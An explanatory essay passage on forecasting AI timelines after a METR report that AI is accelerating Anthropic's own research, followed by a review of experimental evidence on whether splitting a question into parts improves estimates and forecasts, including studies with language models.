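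Filtering can also link inputs that were independent before. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the feedback loop into three steps: better AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better AI. The less someone believes that AI's labour caused the faster progress, the more they should conclude that a given amount of research now improves AI more than they thought. Suppose these are the only two explanations, either is enough alone, and each independently had a 20% chance at the outset. Once the acceleration is known, each has a 56% chance, and ruling one out raises the other to 100%.

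Davidson updated strongly towards early automation of AI research, because the new evidence made him much more confident that better AI provides more labour. He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. Progress had doubled without computing power for experiments running out, which rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still become serious later.

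His distinction is relevant to Kokotajlo's old doubt about early dates and fast takeoffs. A forecaster who learns only that the Automated Coder will arrive early may learn little about takeoff, since less computing power will have built up by then. Finding that AI is already speeding up its own development is more direct evidence that the feedback is strong.

Among the runs that matched the November figure, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The matching runs reached it so soon partly because AI's judgement was already good in them, equalling a median human researcher's by September 2026 in the median case. Further automation then sped up the remaining progress.

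Lifland and colleagues also tried requiring runs to match a second value, an AI-driven factor of 1.2 in May 2026. This moved the forecast later, even though a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months looks fast, because most runs that reach 1.7 in November climb even more steeply. A value as high as 1.7 was unlikely under the model, and the few runs that produce it tend to be ones in which progress is exploding.

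For example, suppose the typical matching run had a factor of only 1.1 in May, and the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives when the factor reaches 5. The extra speed then grew from 0.1 to 0.7, doubling about every two months, and would reach 4 in another five and a half months. If the factor in May was 1.2 instead, the extra speed grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling every 3.3 months, and would take more than eight months to reach 4. A higher estimate for May therefore implies slower growth and a later milestone.

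The May figure therefore matters almost as much as the November one, but is hard to establish in retrospect. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This fits a gradual increase over the summer better than a sudden one in the autumn.

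Filtering also assumes that the model is correct, so it attributes the whole error to the inputs. This weakness grows with the size of the surprise. Suppose a forecaster had thought there was a 10% chance that the model lacked something important, and that a factor of 1.7 had a 20% chance of occurring if it did and a 4% chance if it didn't. Observing that factor would raise the chance that something is missing from 10% to 36%. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in both the inputs and the structure, but reached no firm conclusion about why the model had been wrong.

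### The November forecasts

They also made several simpler extrapolations that don't depend on the full model.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Model runs matching the November figure | February 2027 (median) |
| Research judgement improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Gain in research speed per ECI point, rising steadily | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures for the automation of its research tasks | Late 2027 |
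| Researchers' self-reported speed-up, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The range is narrow, but the methods again have much in common, since each relies on METR's estimate, Anthropic's internal figures or reports from the company's staff. If those staff overestimate how much AI helps them, as people in an earlier METR experiment did, several of the dates are too early.

The forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will exist before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting, and that much of the revision makes up for evidence they should have taken into account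 months earlier.

### Redacted evidence and objections

Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, according to Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the full version. METR also acknowledged that much of the withheld evidence was open to several interpretations.

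Both the doubled pace and the 80% therefore rest on one small team's judgement. Cotra, Davidson, and Lifland and colleagues all revised their views within a week of the team's report, but their revisions share a source, so none is independent evidence for the others.

The public data can be read in other ways. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. A one-off jump to a bigger model should not be extrapolated. If AI is responsible for 80% of the remaining increase, it speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.45. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, finds METR's central result significant but notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to more complex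 work.

The most detailed objections come from Karthik Tadepalli, who had at first endorsed METR's findings. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that computing power for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration, since METR had ruled out only a large role for training compute. This would change Cotra's calculation. If labour alone made software research three times as fast, labour must have increased ninefold. If extra experiment compute accounts for a factor of 1.5, labour has to explain only a factor of 2, which takes a fourfold increase. A role for experiment compute would also weaken Davidson's case against strict bottlenecks, because researchers would have had more computing power to work with.

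Tadepalli's other objection concerns the step from automated AI research to AI that surpasses experts in every field. People with long timelines often expect that step to be slow because they think developers will struggle to collect data in fields outside AI research. METR's report contains no evidence about this. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, and a 50% chance that this happens and AI surpassing experts at nearly everything follows before 2028. By the chain rule, the second step has a 71% chance if the first happens. Someone who accepts the 70% but gives the second step only a 20% chance if the first happens gets a 14% chance of both.

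That disagreement can't be settled with runs of the model, because they all convert research ability into general ability by the same rule, which the AI Futures Model describes as very rough. Discarding runs that don't match the pace of AI research therefore automatically brings forward the date for general ability, without testing the rule.

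## Experiments on whether splitting a question improves the forecast

Splitting a question can make the answer better or worse. Researchers have compared split and direct answers since the 1970s, mostly on questions whose answers they could look up.

### Estimating large quantities

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) gave 151 students up to five estimation problems. About half of each class answered directly. The rest answered smaller questions, and the researchers combined those answers by simple arithmetic. One problem was how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. Students given the split version estimated the population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the packs each Polaroid owner used, and the share of the film that was colour.

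The researchers measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true answer by the smaller. A perfect estimate scores 1, and if the answer is 10, estimates of 2 and 50 both score 5. The table gives median errors for the two groups that answered all five problems. One group could win cash prizes, and the other had to use the full 15 minutes.

| Problem | Answer | Prize group: direct | Prize group: split | 15-minute group: direct | 15-minute group: split |
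|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US families | 57 million | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| High-school dropouts in a year | 2.7 million | 5.4 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid colour film | 51 million | 10.2 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced | 1.8 billion | 18.0 | 7.4 | 9.0 | 5.7 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest | 66.5 million | 831 | 148 | 351 | 185 |

Across 13 comparisons, including those from a third group that answered three of the problems, splitting was significantly better than direct estimation in nine and slightly worse in one. It helped most on the problems the students knew least about, and it prevented many very large errors. On the tobacco problem, 64% of direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of split estimates.

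In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong used ten problems and 280 people to test whether splitting a question helps only when the answer is a large, unfamiliar number. Six problems had answers above three million, and splitting improved the estimates for five of them. For the annual number of car accidents, the average error fell from a factor of 93 to a factor of 1.9. They describe the overall improvement as about twentyfold, but that figure is the median difference between the error ratios with and without splitting. Dividing one ratio by the other gives a typical improvement of three to four times.

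Splitting made estimates less accurate on three of the four problems with small answers. The average error for the number of Argentine immigrants to the United States each year rose from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47. People found each part of that problem as hard to estimate as the whole, so splitting just gave them more estimates to get wrong.

MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends splitting a question only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Forecasting Principles*, report the review's overall finding that splitting reduced error for highly uncertain quantities by 42%, based on 15 tests in three studies. That is a large benefit, but the tests are few and the research comes largely from one small group of researchers.

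### How accurate the parts have to be

When a forecaster multiplies estimates, their errors add up on a logarithmic scale, so Harris's formula for the variance of a sum applies. If n parts are equally uncertain and their errors have correlation r, splitting reduces the random scatter of the estimate only if

σ of each part < σ of the direct estimate / √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

Suppose a direct estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 10, and a forecaster splits the quantity into four parts. If the errors are independent, splitting helps when each part is typically wrong by less than a factor of 3.2. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 2.1, and with perfectly correlated errors it is 1.8. Splitting can therefore still help when errors are correlated, but only if the forecaster knows the parts much better.

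Consistent bias is worse than random error because it doesn't cancel when the estimates are multiplied. In MacGregor and Armstrong's example, overestimating two parts by 20% each makes the product 44% too high. With five parts overestimated by 20% each, the product would be about 2.5 times the true value.

Such a bias may explain the results of Henrion, Fischer and Mullin in *Divide and conquer?* (1993). They asked people for probability distributions of almanac quantities. Some people gave five points of the distribution directly, while others gave the same points for each component. Splitting had no significant effect on the accuracy of the medians or on calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies, but it reversed the direction of the errors. People who answered directly tended to guess too low, and many true values were above their 99th percentile. Splitting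 led people to guess too high in general, with many true values below the 1st percentile.

If the same reversal occurred in a forecast of the computing power AI needs, splitting would move the timeline later without making it more accurate. In the 1975 study, 11 students who devised their own split did slightly worse than 11 who received one from the researchers, but the difference was not significant.

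### Extending time series

Splitting has also helped people forecast time series. In Edmundson (1990), *Decomposition; a strategy for judgemental forecasting*, people estimated a series' trend, seasonal pattern and random component separately. A 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, quoted in the forum post *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, reports that combining these estimates was more accurate than forecasting the series as a whole. In a 2005 study, splitting also helped when people separately estimated the effects of several special events that had disturbed a series at once.

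Another approach is to separate forces that push in opposite directions. To forecast road deaths, for example, an analyst can forecast the miles people drive, which tend to rise, and the deaths per mile, which tend to fall, then multiply the two. Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum tested this on 12 time series in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*. The method cut the error by more than half in the nine series that met its conditions at least partly, and made little difference in the other three.

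These results are encouraging for forecasts of effective compute, since chip prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency each have a history that an analyst can extrapolate from. They are less relevant to forecasts of how much effective compute a given level of AI will need.

Lawrence and colleagues also summarise a warning from Goodwin and Wright (1993) that splitting can reduce accuracy if the smaller judgements are psychologically more complex or less familiar than the original one, or if making so many of them tires people out. Chains of conditional probabilities can easily have all of these problems. The seventh step of a chain requires the forecaster to imagine a world in which six other things have already happened, whereas a direct question such as "Will AI automate its own research by 2032?", though hard, concerns the world as the forecaster sees it.

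### Multiplying the probabilities of single events

The forum post argues that this evidence has little bearing on multiplying the probabilities of events that must all happen, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did. Both tasks involve multiplying by conditional quantities. In the experiment, the researchers multiplied each student's estimate of the share of camera owners who have a Polaroid by other shares. But the students had met camera owners, whereas nobody has experienced a world with the algorithms for AGI but without cheap chips to run them. Researchers can also look up the true share of Polaroid owners, but they can judge probabilities only over many forecasts, because a single event either happens or doesn't.

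If a student guesses too high a share for cameras and too low a share for Polaroids, the errors offset each other, but a forecaster who fails to condition on earlier successes will usually make every later probability too low.

One reader of the post gave sport as a counterexample. A forecaster can estimate a team's chance of winning the football World Cup by multiplying its chances in successive matches, adjusting for recent results. This is a proper use of the chain rule, but the forecaster can check the estimates for each match against thousands of past matches.

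At least two experiments more closely resemble AI forecasting. In *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) asked 36 people to forecast real events. They compared direct forecasts of compound events, which combine simpler ones, with forecasts calculated from people's separate and conditional probabilities. The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated and no better at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't.

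In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), splitting helped. Graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions directly, and also gave probabilities conditional on a related event, which the researchers combined mathematically. The combined answers were more accurate than the direct ones and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. The researchers' explanation is that combining the answers reduced random errors and made the probabilities less extreme.

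This second method averages over scenarios, and evidence that it works doesn't show that multiplying steps works, because errors combine differently in the two methods. Suppose every judgement has an independent random error of 10 percentage points. A forecaster thinks an outcome has a 70% chance if a related event happens and a 50% chance if it doesn't, and gives the event itself a 50% chance. The average is 60%, with an error of only about 7 points. Multiplying two steps of 70% each gives 49%, with an error of about 10 points, which is no better than a direct guess. The average also has to lie between the two conditional probabilities, while a product is lower than any of its steps.

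A commenter on the forum post objected that the evidence *against* splitting was equally weak, and the writer changed the title to *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*.

### Two biases that pull in different directions

Splitting a question can make the estimated probability too high or too low, depending partly on whether all the parts must happen or any one of them is enough.

When people directly judge the probability that several things will all happen, they tend to put it too high. In a 1973 experiment, Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose between two bets. They could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, replacing the marble each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although their chance of winning was only 0.9⁷, or 48%. People apparently start from the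 90% and don't lower it enough. When one success is enough, they tend to put the probability too low. Most preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws, again with replacement, from a bag with 10% red, although that bet had a 52% chance of winning.

Bar-Hillel's finding that people overestimate conjunctions is a good argument for multiplying, and it counters the worry that multiplying many stages gives too low an answer (the multiple-stage fallacy). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found that their product was far below their intuitive estimate. Their intuition could have been too high because people overestimate conjunctions, or their product could have been too low because they had not conditioned enough, and we can't tell which from the gap alone. Multiplying was certain to give the right answer in Bar-Hillel's experiment because the draws were independent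 and their probabilities were known, but neither is true of steps towards AGI.

The other bias is that people give an event a higher total probability when they estimate its parts separately, as Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed in 1994. In one study, people estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause at 58% on average. When others estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%. Naming a cause brings it to mind and makes it seem more likely, and few people lower their estimates of the other causes to compensate.

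The effect on an AI forecast depends on which side the forecaster unpacks. Listing several routes to AGI will tend to make an early date look more likely, while listing ways that war, regulation or a depression could prevent AGI will make an early date look less likely. The AGI forecast listed five separate obstacles, with a combined 62% chance of derailing progress. A single question about whether anything would derail progress might well have produced a lower figure. A forecaster could check for this effect by unpacking both sides equally, but there is no natural way to count routes and obstacles.

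### Does splitting just make people think longer?

Another reader of the forum post argued that people who split a question spend more effort on it, so an improvement may come from the extra thought. If so, a forecaster could do just as well by spending the extra time on the original question. A different comment was that supplied sub-questions might instead take time away from the ones people would have thought of themselves.

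The 1975 experiment partly tests whether extra effort explains the benefit of splitting, because one group had to work for the full 15 minutes whether or not their questions were split. Splitting still reduced that group's median error on four of the five problems, but by at most a factor of 1.9. In the group that answered three problems with no minimum time, splitting reduced the median error on the tobacco problem from a factor of 103 to 2.1. This suggests that extra effort explains some but not all of the benefit. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers also changed the wording and order of the questions between groups.

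### Language models

Researchers can control effort more easily with language models and ask them far more questions. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 questions that resolved that December. Compared with asking only for a probability, the "event decomposition" prompt worsened the Brier score by 0.007, which was not statistically significant. The models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, not much better than always answering 50%, so the models may have had little relevant knowledge to organise. The researchers scored only the final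 percentage and did not calculate it from separate sub-forecasts, so they did not model dependence between the answers.

Their second study did include a prompt about dependence, and it made forecasts significantly worse, by 0.023. The prompt, which superforecasters had written, told the model to think of two or three related statements, give new odds for the original event if each was true, and then settle on overall odds. It did not have the model estimate how likely the related statements were, or the odds of the event if they were false, so it left out most of the terms that the law of total probability requires. The result applies only to this incomplete procedure, and a prompt that covered every term might do better.

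*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) tested splitting on 500 questions about current affairs. An AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions for each question. GPT-5 researched and forecast the sub-questions, and Gemini 3 Pro read the results before forecasting the main question. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132.

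This result is borderline, though Bosse and colleagues call it significant. Splitting came out ahead in 94.4% of their resamples of the questions. The agents also did additional research for the sub-questions, two days after the original research. A comparison in which the agents spent the same effort on the main question would show whether splitting itself helped.

The extra material made the probabilities better calibrated but didn't help the model tell which events would happen. Of the score's two components, the average calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but the forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from events that didn't (from 0.091 to 0.083, where higher is better). The 1996 experiment with business students similarly found that splitting made probabilities less extreme. Nobody modelled the dependence between sub-questions in the Gemini experiment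 either. Gemini saw the sub-forecasts together and combined them by its own judgement.

A model also has to choose useful sub-questions. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem, defining a crux as a factual question on which a model's own repeated forecasts disagree and whose answer could change the conclusion. For each of 59 college basketball games, a model first read scouting reports on both teams and predicted the cruxes. It then forecast the game nine times from the same reports. The researchers compared every pair of forecasts to find the actual disagreements, and grouped cruxes that meant the same thing.

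Only 13.4% of the groups contained both predicted and actual cruxes, compared with the 39.2% expected if the two lists had been random halves of one pool. For 15 questions from Metaculus, the share was 39.9%, compared with an expected 70.9%. These shortfalls mean that the two lists were largely about different things, not that the model would have done better by guessing. For one game, the model predicted that free-throw shooting would be decisive, but its forecasts differed over matters such as how many turnovers one team had forced in an earlier match.

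The study did not measure any change in accuracy, and it compared cruxes one by one without modelling how they depend on each other. It also counted every crux equally, so the ones the model missed may not have mattered much. The main tests used small models, and in the Metaculus test the model predicted the cruxes without seeing the web searches behind the forecasts. Still, the result is a reason not to let a model choose the sub-questions before it has tried to answer the main one. Reber and colleagues instead propose generating many forecasts first and splitting the question where the forecasts disagree.

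CruxBench, another 2026 test, measures whether the answer to a model's chosen crux moves the price in a prediction market. According to Reber and colleagues, the best model scored 0.016 bits of information, compared with 0.007 for picking a moment at random.

### Questions that take years to resolve

The almanac questions already had answers on the day of the experiment, and Bosse and colleagues' questions all resolved within about ten weeks. Over ten weeks, a sub-question often leads a researcher to a useful fact, such as the date of a scheduled vote. No such fact exists for most sub-questions about AI in 2035, so extra research should help less. Shared causes also have more time to act over a longer period. A collapse in investment would hardly affect two unrelated events next month, but over ten years it could delay progress in chips, algorithms and robots at the same time.

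The evidence most strongly supports splitting quantities that span many orders of magnitude, if people know the parts well. Cotra's calculation of the computing power a developer can afford largely fits this description, but her estimate of the computing power needed does not, because published estimates of the brain's computation alone differ by a factor of 100,000 or more. The only direct test covered here of multiplying a chain of conditional probabilities had 36 participants and found no benefit.

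The forum post suggests an experiment in which four forecasters make 70 forecasts in under six hours, splitting some questions and answering others directly. An experiment of that size could detect only a very large effect. In Schoenegger and colleagues' data, the difference between a question's split and direct scores had a standard deviation of 0.128. With that much noise, an experiment would need about 1,600 questions, each forecast both ways, for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement as small as the one Bosse and colleagues found.

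Even that would not be enough for questions about AI, since a single surprise can decide many of them at once. If the differences in score had a correlation of just 0.05, 1,600 questions would be as informative as 20 independent ones, by Harris's formula. Researchers could instead use questions from many fields that resolve sooner, give both groups equal time, and combine the same sub-forecasts twice, once as if independent and once using the forecasters' conditional probabilities. This would measure the value of modelling dependence within a year or two, but only for questions that resolve that quickly.
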